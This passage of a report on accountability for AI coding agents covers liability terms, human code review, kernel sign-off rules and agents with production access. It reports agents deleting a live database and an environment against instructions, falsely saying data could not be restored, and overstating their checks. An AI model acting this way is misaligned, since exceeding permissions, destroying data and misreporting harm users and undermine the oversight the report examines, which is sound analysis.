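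The shop would then want to recover its $500,000 from the provider. Under terms like those that Treude collected, the shop would have accepted the service as is and agreed to check the output itself, so it might recover nothing. If it overcame those clauses but a cap like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms applied, it would recover at most the $1,200 it had paid for the service. A larger customer might have negotiated a higher limit. An indemnity for copyright claims would not help, because nobody is accusing the shop of copying.

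If customers sued both the shop and the provider, an indemnity as broad as Replit's or JetBrains's could let the provider ask the shop to cover the provider's costs. Whether a court would enforce that demand would depend on the indemnity's wording and on national law, especially if the provider had been careless.

The engineer who approved the change would normally pay nothing. The shop would have a better chance of recovering its money if an outside contractor had used the agent to do the work, because the shop could claim under its agreement with the contractor, which might contain no comparable cap. The contractor would have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the provider under the provider's terms.

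## Human review and sign-off in place of the agent's accountability

The providers' terms make customers responsible for checking an agent's output, and most software teams do this by having a named engineer approve each pull request. If an agent's payment retry code later charges people twice, the company knows which engineer to ask. But she can give a useful answer only if she understood the code when she approved it and had a real chance to reject it.

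### What an approval records

Farrag and Saber studied what evidence would remain if someone asked, months later, who had checked a change. They read 121 documents, covering four coding agents, GitHub's controls on the agents' work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They organized the results in an Accountability Event Map, which describes their nine events along five dimensions: authority, execution, verification, consequence and record. Under verification, the map also shows whether the software enforces the check.

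The table summarizes the map for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent. It omits consequence because GitHub's terms make the user responsible without distinguishing between events. A dash means the map treats the question as not applicable.

| Event | Who acts | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | A person with write access | – | Issue assignment |
| Plan | The agent | A person can review it but need not | Plan visible in the session |
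| Writing the change | The agent, with a person as co-author | – | Signed commit that links to the session log |
| Opening the pull request | The agent | – | The pull request |
| Running automated checks | – | A person must allow the run, unless the team turns this off | – |
| Review | – | Advised only | A comment, if the reviewer submits one |
| Approval | Someone other than the person who assigned the task | Required only if the team sets it up | A submitted review |
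| Merge | A person | GitHub bars the agent from merging its own pull request | Merge event |
| Deployment | Named reviewers | Required only if the team sets it up | Deployment approval |

The last column looks fairly complete, but each record shows only that an action took place. GitHub's audit log records that a person submitted a review, but has no field for whether the review was an approval or just a comment, or for what the reviewer looked at. It keeps the entry for 180 days. Farrag and Saber found no document, for any of the four agents, that describes a record of the user doing the checking that the terms require. Even an enforced control has this weakness. By default, GitHub runs no automated workflows on Copilot's pull request until a person clicks a button. GitHub advises reading the code first, but a person can click the button without doing so.

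Claims that a set of documents omits something are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber made eight narrower claims of this kind, and later readers refuted five. Those readers also checked the claim about missing records and did not refute it, though a vendor could still keep a record without describing it publicly.

Cursor's approval feature can approve changes below the team's risk limit without a human reviewer. It withholds approval if another AI reviewer reports a problem that needs a human, and Cursor states that the feature does not replace a full code review. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot's code review, but an administrator must enable the option first.

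For years, teams have used bots to merge routine updates under fixed rules, such as accepting any minor update that passes the tests. Cursor's agent instead judges each change individually. It may also run under the account of whoever configured it, so its approval can look like that person's. If the payments team sets the risk limit in January and the agent approves the retry code in June, an engineer can explain the limit but may know nothing about the code.

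### What review achieved before agents

Long before coding agents existed, an approval was weak evidence that a reviewer had checked the code. In a Microsoft study cited by Farrag and Saber, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments into nine categories. Code improvements made up 29 per cent of the comments, and defects came fourth with 14 per cent. Another study put possible defects at about 15 per cent of comments and maintainability at 50 per cent or more. At Google, engineers committed 70 per cent of changes within 24 hours of sending them out for review, and more than 80 per cent of changes went through at most one round of comments.

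Review can still be useful despite these figures. They are shares of comments, so they don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed, and a single comment about a double charge could matter more than fifty about variable names. Farrag and Saber also cite research on three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, where components whose changes received little participation in review had more defects after release.

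Code review used to be much more formal. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A trained moderator led a small group through the code with a written checklist, the group recorded each defect, and the code passed only after someone had verified the repairs. Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80 per cent of errors before testing. Later research found that people noticed most defects while reading alone before the meeting, which encouraged teams to drop the meetings. Teams also lost a useful record of what reviewers had looked for and found, because a modern approval may leave only a name and a time.

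### Approval without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "ritual review" for approval that no longer depends on the reviewer's understanding. The paper distinguishes a reviewer's authority, the formal right to approve a change, from her capacity, the ability to work out in the available time what the change does and how it could fail. If a change goes ahead when nobody has both authority and capacity, the result is a responsibility vacuum.

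One argument about human sign-off compares the number of changes that need approval in a given period with the number a reviewer can properly understand in that period. Suppose an engineer has three hours a week for review and needs half an hour to understand a typical change. If the agents open six changes a week, she can read and answer for all of them. If they open thirty, she has six minutes for each. She can still approve them all on time by checking only that the tests passed, and the repository will record the same thirty approvals as if she had read the code.

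Romanchuk and Bondar claim that beyond some ratio of G to H, review stops working rather than just getting worse. They also argue that adding automated tests speeds up the collapse. Checking that tests passed is faster than reading the code, so a hurried reviewer relies on the tests more as their number grows, even though they check only what somebody thought to specify.

The sudden collapse is an assumption presented without data. The engineer could read the six riskiest changes properly, skim the other twenty-four, and still answer for the ones that mattered most. The argument about tests also conflates protecting customers with making sure someone understands the code. A test that cuts the connection just after a payment succeeds will catch the double charge even if the reviewer has stopped reading, so customers may be safer even though nobody understands the code as well as before. But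 the tests don't ensure that anyone can explain a fault they miss.

The conclusion also depends on how the company organises its work. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that the number of changes can grow without limit, that each one needs individual approval, and that the company prefers speed to careful checking. A manager who let the agents open only ten changes a week would remove much of the problem, but would also lose some of the output that made the agents attractive.

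### How much review agents' work gets

For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026), Dorner, Thode and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank between December 2024 and November 2025. The median developer spent about three hours a week on code review. Over the next five years, 47 per cent expected to spend more time on it, 30 per cent about the same and 23 per cent less.

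Many of the developers brought up AI, although the questions did not focus on it. They expected to have much more code to read, with models handling routine checks while people concentrated on design and business logic. Several thought people would have to remain responsible, partly for legal reasons. One expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. These were predictions about tools that have since changed a great deal.

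In a more recent study at one large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. This isn't directly comparable with Dorner and colleagues' three hours, because the researchers invited only people who had recently commented on a pull request. But 56 per cent said that keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22 per cent said it had become easier.

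Thirty-five per cent of reviewers also said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 41 per cent felt pressure to go faster at least that often. One interviewee said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These answers are the closest thing to direct evidence of ritual review, but they come from a single company, and 9 per cent of the invited developers answered the survey.

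Authors' weaker grasp of their own changes may matter more than the lack of time. Twenty-four per cent of respondents said that at least half the time, the author could not explain or justify a change. Almost half said this happened more often than before AI, and about a quarter said less often. One interviewee described asking authors about a choice and hearing that "AI just did this and I left it like that". Reviewers could once skim because somebody else had thought about every line, but when the author hasn't read the code, the reviewer may be the only person who does.

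Although some other things had got worse, 31 per cent of respondents said that authors ignored their comments less often than before, compared with 24 per cent who said it happened more often.

Measurements from software tools also show a backlog. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work, covering 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review grew to more than five times as long, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. Other things may also have changed between those periods.

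In open-source projects, most of the agents' work seems to get no human review at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent, and a human took part visibly in only 16 per cent. It would be easy to conclude that people ignore agents' work, but human authors in the same repositories got hardly more attention:

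| In repositories with both kinds of author | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed pull requests that only humans reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that were instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often but did different things. A comment telling the agent to fix a failing test counts as participation even if the commenter never looked at the code. But a maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so the figures may understate how much people check.

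It is also unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that if the agent is the author, the engineer who gave it the task is an independent reviewer, and independent review has become more common. If the agent is only a tool, the same engineer is reviewing her own work, and independent review has sharply declined. Treating the agent as a tool is safer for accountability, because the engineer who wrote the vague ticket for the retry code is unlikely to notice what the ticket left out.

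### Faults that get through

Findings differ on whether agents' merged code is worse than humans', though less careful review should let more faults through. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), projects reverted, or undid, 11.5 per cent of human-written pull requests within 90 days and 10.5 per cent of Claude Code's, a difference small enough to be chance. Agents as a group were less likely than humans to introduce code patterns associated with security problems, though Claude Code was about twice as likely.

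*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories and reached a less favourable result. Agent-written code needed more corrective maintenance than human code and introduced more security weaknesses. Both studies could be right, because a team usually reverts a change only when the fault is obvious and undoing it is easier than repairing it. The second study also found that agents' code created more maintenance work in projects that merged more code without review. Review may well have prevented some of that work, but projects that skip review may also be careless about testing, which could explain part of the difference.

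### Who may sign

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they had to decide who vouches for a change long before agents began writing code. Contributors to the Linux kernel must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. This certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own Signed-off-by line and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that looks for bugs must state plainly what it could not build, test or reproduce, and must never send a report itself.

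The kernel's rule holds the submitter responsible before any reviewer. This makes sense, because the submitter chose to use the agent and could question it or rerun the task while the session still existed. The signature doesn't prove that the submitter read the code. But a submitter who signs without reading has broken a written rule, and the maintainers know whose later patches to distrust.

Kernel reviewers have their own line, "Reviewed-by". According to Gerrit's documentation, a reviewer who adds it declares, "I have carried out a technical review of this patch". This is close to the record that Farrag and Saber could not find in the commercial documents. The statement is still only the reviewer's word, but it is more specific than a click on an approval button.

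The Linux kernel developers agreed more easily on human accountability than on whether contributors should disclose AI use. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable at a 2025 meeting, and that the policy later shipped with Linux 7.0. At first, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version. In July, Brauner's *coding-assistants* (2026) proposed replacing these details with "LLM", because the model names gave companies free advertising and were of little use to maintainers. At least one maintainer was already deleting the lines.

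Another developer wanted to drop the requirement because the data were unreliable and nobody had said what they were for. In the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that the lines were already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel, but he lost the argument. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes an October report that the requirement will be dropped. Contributors should instead use the cover letter to describe how they made a patch, and the permanent changelog need not include this information. The latest version of the kernel's documentation no longer mentions the line.

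According to the blog, nobody will be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a later defect. That is a loss for anyone studying why faults happen, but it matters less for accountability, because the sign-off rule stayed the same throughout and a maintainer who finds the defect still knows whom to ask.

Other projects and companies have very different rules. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, which produces a version of Linux, requires human review of every pull request. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the Ghostty terminal project automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. The software company StrongDM, by contrast, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

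Ghostty's rule saves maintainers a lot of reading, but it checks the contributor rather than the change, which has become less reliable. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that reviewers used to go easier on colleagues who usually wrote working code, but now must review every change "as if an intern has written the code", because they can't tell how closely the colleague was involved.

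### Inspecting evidence instead of every line

Aleti and colleagues accept that people cannot read everything agents write, and propose that reviewers inspect evidence instead. A reviewer would check whether the change meets the requirements, what assumptions the agent made, why it made its main decisions, and where it was unsure. Software would summarize the agent's activity and link each part of the code to the requirement behind it. For the retry code, the reviewer might see the rule against charging twice, the test for it, the result, and a note that nobody had tried the code with the real bank.

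Human sign-off could work well if the evidence comes from something other than the agent's own description. Agents often overstate what they have checked, so a tidy summary from the agent might make a bad change easier to approve. The harness can supply the test results directly. The reviewer then has to judge whether the test is the right one, which may take five minutes instead of the hour needed to read the whole change. If a fault gets past the test, the reviewer can at least explain why she thought the test was enough.

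Romanchuk and Bondar would object that such evidence is another substitute for reading the code. The objection is fair if the reviewer only checks that the test passed, but less so if she reads the test. Aleti and colleagues have not tried the idea with real reviewers, so nobody knows how many faults people would catch this way.

They also suggest continuing review after the merge. Agents would watch the released program for unusual behaviour, and the team would treat the code as provisional. This suits problems such as a slow page or a memory leak, which engineers can fix once they notice them, but it suits the retry code less well, because the first sign of trouble would be a customer who had paid twice.

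### Smaller and better-prepared changes

Large changes are the most common complaint in Newman and colleagues' survey. Forty-seven per cent of respondents said changes were too large at least half the time, and 60 per cent said this had become more frequent. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by five coding agents, gives another reason to limit the size of changes. Some agents seemed to introduce more quality problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much code each agent had changed.

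Only 18 per cent of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks oversized changes, but 11 per cent, more than half of those who had come across it, ranked it among the two most helpful measures they knew. Such a rule does not reduce the total amount of code, though. An agent could split the retry feature into eight small pull requests that each look harmless, and the double charge might arise only from how two of them interact, so someone would still have to read all eight together.

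More respondents, 27 per cent, chose requiring authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to, and another 26 per cent chose giving reviewers more context about what the author intended. Both measures again give reviewers an author who can answer questions, and neither requires new technology. Newman and colleagues asked only which measures seemed helpful and did not test whether the measures reduced faults.

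### A model as the reviewer

If people can't keep up, another model could do the reviewing. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of respondents had already used AI to review code. Most reported that it made their reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). Yet those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. This doesn't show that AI review fails to save time, because the people with the longest queues may have been the most likely to use it.

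Fifty-four per cent of respondents said that at least half the time the AI's comments failed to catch all the important problems, and 46 per cent worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones. Twelve comments about naming may therefore use up attention that the reviewer would have given to the payment logic.

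Records from open-source projects provide similar evidence. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45 per cent of those reviewed only by AI agents, compared with 68 per cent of those reviewed only by humans. It also looked more closely at 98 unmerged pull requests with AI-only review, and in 60 per cent of them no more than 30 per cent of the review comments were useful. The difference in merge rates is weaker evidence, since maintainers may leave AI to review the changes they care least about. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 56.5 per cent of human reviewers' suggestions and a significantly lower share of those from AI agents.

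A reviewing model is also less independent than a colleague if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. One developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey predicted that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". A model from another provider might catch more. The payments team could test this with little effort by planting a double charge and nine other known faults in old pull requests, running both models on them several times, and counting the faults each one misses.

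Even a reviewer that caught all ten would solve only the problem of quality. A model faces no consequences for approving a bad change, and engineers do not feel accountable to it as they do to a colleague. Kamalı and colleagues therefore propose a process in which models help prepare the pull request, suggest reviewers and comment on the code, but a person decides whether to accept it. That person still needs enough time to disagree with the model, or approval becomes a formality again.

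Romanchuk and Bondar suggest giving responsibility to someone who owns a whole batch of changes or a whole system, rather than to whoever approves each change. On the payments team, one engineer might answer for everything the agents do to the retry service. She would have to explain why she let the agents make thirty changes that week, which ones she chose to read, and why she trusted the tests for the rest. Holding her responsible would be fair only if she also had the power to slow the agents down.

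## Agents with production access and on call

Reviewers can block an agent's pull request, but some agents also have production access, so they can run commands on the live system that customers use. Those commands take effect before anyone reviews them. If one causes damage, the people repairing it need a true account from the agent within minutes.

### The deleted database at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of subscription software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform where people build and publish programs by describing them in plain language. By SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

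Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings were only text in a conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze on changes. The application used a single database for both experiments and real data, and the agent had direct access to it.

Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also said it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. The admission was useful, but the panic may be only a plausible reason the model gave afterwards.

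The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July saying that Replit's rollback had worked after all. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent could not read Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing. A human responder who did not know could have said so and looked it up.

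If Lemkin had believed the agent's statement, he might have given up on data that he could restore. He told Fortune that he would now challenge a statement like that. This is sensible, but it leaves the checking to someone who may know less about the system than anyone else involved.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly answered for the deletion, saying it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and live use, better restore functions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. SaaStr wondered whether it was partly at fault, since it had never suspected that development and live use shared one database.

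Separating the databases protects later users even if the agent has not improved, but the protection is incomplete. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, but publishing the application carries changes in that database's structure, including deleted tables, over to the live one. A user who publishes without checking these changes could therefore still complete a deletion that the agent began.

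### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

Lemkin was working without a developer, but engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a comparable accident in December 2025. Customers in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a tool for examining cloud bills. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

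Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but the company said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

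These explanations are compatible, because the access controls allowed the deletion and Kiro chose to make it. An engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage by hand, as Amazon says, but a careful engineer might not have chosen deletion as the repair. Amazon's explanation leaves out that choice. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

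Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has described the output Kiro gave the engineer, so outsiders cannot judge whether it reported the deletion accurately. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem and publicly answered for the disruption. By calling it user error, the company put the blame on the nearest human operator, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But its remedies went beyond correcting one engineer and included staff training and mandatory peer review for production access.

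The disruption was minor. Amazon says no customer asked about it, and the Financial Times notes that an AWS outage two months earlier was far more severe. Employees also described a second disruption, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected only systems outside AWS.

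### The disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times then reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

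Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that it does not require such sign-off, and it said in a blog post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. Writers who cite the sign-off rule as an established response to agent failures are therefore relying on a leaked note that Amazon disputes.

NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. Each change to these systems would need two reviews. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The idea of a second reviewer predates the reset. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes a finding that some earlier failures happened where two-person authorisation was missing or someone had bypassed it.

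This measure is consistent with Amazon's denial, since it applies to important systems whether or not an engineer used AI. It is also easier to enforce than the disputed rule. Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so that rule might have required a senior engineer for a large share of all changes. Someone would also have had to decide how much help from a model made a change "AI-assisted".

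It remains unclear how much AI contributed to the March failures. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but this reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

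*Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* quotes Business Insider's account of an incident on 2 March, when customers saw incorrect delivery times and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. An internal review reportedly named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor. This may be the incident with the wiki. If so, the disagreement is over how much to blame a tool whose advice a person chose to follow, much like the one over Kiro. It would also mean that an agent without production access can help cause an outage if an engineer with access acts on its advice.

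### Agents as first responders

Engineers at Amazon gave Kiro a particular job, whereas an on-call agent would start work whenever an alert fired, including at night when nobody was watching. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies should want such agents. Teams set their alert thresholds to avoid waking people for nothing, he says, so they ignore small warnings such as a 3 per cent slowdown. An agent could investigate every warning. It would close false alarms with its reasoning attached, fix what it could, and page an engineer only for a new problem, with the evidence ready.

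Tane has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a product, Polylane, around it, but his proposed first step is cautious. A team would choose its noisiest alert and give an agent read-only access to the logs, measurements and release history. For two weeks, the agent would post its diagnosis before any engineer looked, and the team would count how often people concluded something the agent had not. This would be a fair test on a familiar alert, but there may be no serious failure in those two weeks, and the noisiest alert is probably not the one that precedes a disaster.

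Some companies have gone further. Google's *AI in SRE* describes the development of autonomous agents for complex on-call duties, and Anthropic already uses an agent as the first responder when its automated system for building and testing code fails. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, explains how the work is divided:

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
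| Detection | Reads alerts and applies written rules on whether to page someone | Report problems themselves or open an incident |
| Diagnosis | Sends subagents to check logs, measurements and recent changes, then posts an analysis | Question the analysis and suggest other causes |
| Repair | Recommends a step or opens a pull request | Review, merge and deploy the fix |
| Follow-up | Checks that the fix worked and adds a lesson to a shared file | Read the weekly handover and revise the instructions |

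In one case, a colleague told Malhotra at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. The agent traced this to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning. A feature flag is a switch that turns code on or off without a new release. The agent judged it safe to turn the flag off. Malhotra asked the colleague to do so, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Malhotra would once have spent about an hour on this.

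The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Malhotra concedes it isn't always right the first time but gives no error rate. He is also describing a product his employer sells. The stakes are lower than for the payments team, because a fault in Anthropic's test system mainly delays the company's own engineers.

In most of this arrangement, a person has to approve a repair before it takes effect. Malhotra has also built a separate agent that runs with his permissions. It releases a new feature to a small share of traffic, watches for trouble, and automatically increases or reduces that share. Amazon employees said that Kiro could similarly do whatever its operator could. Malhotra's agent has a narrower task, and reducing a feature's traffic is usually much easier to reverse than deleting an environment.

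### When the repair makes things worse

Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane's post a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, expects on-call agents to fix many problems successfully, but only if they have permission to act on the live system without asking. He also expects them to eventually meet a failure too complex for them. Tane expects the agent to page an engineer at that point. Hochstein fears that it will first attempt repairs that make the failure worse, leaving engineers to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did.

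Suppose the bank's system slows down one night, and customers' payments succeed but the confirmations arrive late. An on-call agent sees what look like failed payments and raises the retry limit from five to ten. More customers pay twice, and the extra requests slow the bank's system further, so the agent raises the limit again. An engineer who joins an hour later finds a slow system, thousands of duplicate charges and a retry limit that nobody on the team chose. She may have to stop the agent from changing the limit again while she works.

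A tired engineer could make the same first mistake, but Hochstein argues that people know roughly what to expect from a human colleague, whereas agents behave in unfamiliar ways. He cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways people would consider unreasonable in a teammate. He expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

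Hochstein is describing a future incident, but the Kiro disruption was arguably a mild example of one, if employees are right that engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Command-line agents also tend to keep working after a run can no longer succeed, and an on-call agent that did the same would page someone too late.

A team can reduce this risk without relying on the agent's judgement. The harness could page an engineer after one failed repair and remove the agent's permission to make changes as soon as she takes over. Engineers would lose some of the sleep that Tane promises, but only on nights when the first repair fails.

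Whether a repair succeeds depends heavily on the diagnosis, and Anthropic's reliability engineers have found Claude uneven at diagnosing problems. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, told a conference in London in March that the engineers had found Claude extremely good at reading large quantities of logs. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response* gives the example of a New Year's Eve incident in which Claude Opus 4.5 found that the program had no code to handle a particular error. According to daily.dev, Claude also caught a case of fraud that the team would otherwise have missed.

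But Claude repeatedly confused correlation with causation. It once diagnosed a shortage of capacity when the fault was a broken cache. A cache stores earlier results so that servers don't have to repeat work, and without it they can look overloaded. A team that accepted Claude's diagnosis might have added servers and left the fault in place. Palcuie also found Claude's postmortems readable but shallow, because they missed the underlying causes and Claude did not know the history of older systems.

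As evidence that Claude could not replace his colleagues, Palcuie said, "My team exists, we're hiring for many positions", according to Briefly. He added that many people would not be surprised if it could later. Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may diagnose faults better. Malhotra's set-up also addresses part of the problem by giving the agent a record of past incidents. In one entry, written after Malhotra had guessed a cause from a settings file, the agent advised readers to "query the data first, then theorize".

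### Losing touch with the system

If agents become good at routine incidents, engineers will be left with the ones that agents cannot solve. InfoQ (2026) calls this the Leftover Principle, in a report on the ideas of Uptime Labs, a company that sells incident training. Engineers would face these harder incidents with less practice on easy ones, and they would join late, without having seen how the failure developed.

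Great Circle (2026) predicts that engineers will first lose their current knowledge of the system. Someone who had worked on the payment service last week might notice that a number looked odd, but she would not if an agent had done that work. Engineers would later lose skill as well, because those who rarely investigate faults get worse at it. Palcuie also warned that relying on AI too much could weaken his colleagues' skills.

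This argument is plausible, but none of these writers offers measurements of engineers before and after their teams adopted agents, and Uptime Labs would benefit if companies bought more training. Still, the worry is hard to dismiss after aviation accidents such as the crash of Air France Flight 447, which Hochstein also mentions, where pilots had to take over suddenly from an automated system in an unusual situation.

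On-call work is also hard on people. Palcuie calls it a tax on humans, who go from sleep to commanding an incident in half a second and must still look presentable at work at nine. An engineer learns little from being woken for the same false alarm every Saturday. The payments team could let the agent handle those alarms and have engineers diagnose some of the more interesting incidents themselves, during working hours and before reading the agent's analysis. It could also time them in practice drills twice a year, which would reveal any decline before a real outage did.

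The engineer accountable for an on-call agent needs this practice most. If she no longer knows how the payment service normally behaves, she can't tell a good repair from a bad one, and customers can take little assurance from her being on the rota.

### Blaming AI for outages

Companies could more easily decide how much access to give agents if they knew how often AI causes outages. The figure that gets the most attention comes from a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 per cent said their organisation had experienced a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Undo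 sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, so it profits if companies worry about AI-written code.

Even if every answer was accurate, 81 per cent would not mean that AI-written code is riskier. Suppose a company uses AI for 40 per cent of its changes, and these changes cause incidents exactly as often as the others. If the company has three incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is

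1 − 0.6³ = 0.78

or 78 per cent. With four incidents, the chance rises to 87 per cent. The survey's headline figure is therefore about what one would expect from large companies with a few incidents each, even if AI made no difference to the risk.

The survey also found that 93 per cent of the leaders had seen an AI hallucination lead to a wrong diagnosis of a fault. This fits Palcuie's experience, but the figure does not measure how often such errors occurred. The leaders reported that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. This second figure is more relevant to accountability because engineers cannot explain code they do not understand, though it is presumably the leaders' estimate and not a measurement.

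Amazon has the opposite interest, since it sells AI coding tools, and it says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with them. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon stood by this claim when The Register asked about it after the March outages, but gave no data that would let anyone check it. A useful comparison would need incidents per thousand changes, with and without AI, on similar systems.

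Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two outages in November 2026 that show how easily people could blame AI by mistake. On 12 November, Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day. An earlier network upgrade had introduced a fault that stayed hidden until a later change exposed it. Microsoft has said that AI agents were not involved, though it had not yet published its full report when Roda wrote.

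The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the United States for more than four hours. A contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre when a router began flooding other routers in the air traffic control system with data. The backup communications ran on the same network. Three days earlier, the FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic to the whole country. Officials did not link that system to the failure, though anyone going by the timing alone would have suspected it.

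Both outages followed a routine change that the existing safeguards failed to catch or contain, as did many of the outages people attribute to agents. A sudden failure after a change is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it. Investigators need to know which change caused the failure, who or what made it, and whether a person without AI would probably have done the same.

Public records sometimes leave these questions out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. Another entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), states as fact that AI-assisted code caused outages at both Amazon's shop and AWS. Amazon disputes the cause and says that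 AWS was not involved. A count of the database's entries would therefore include some unresolved disputes as facts.

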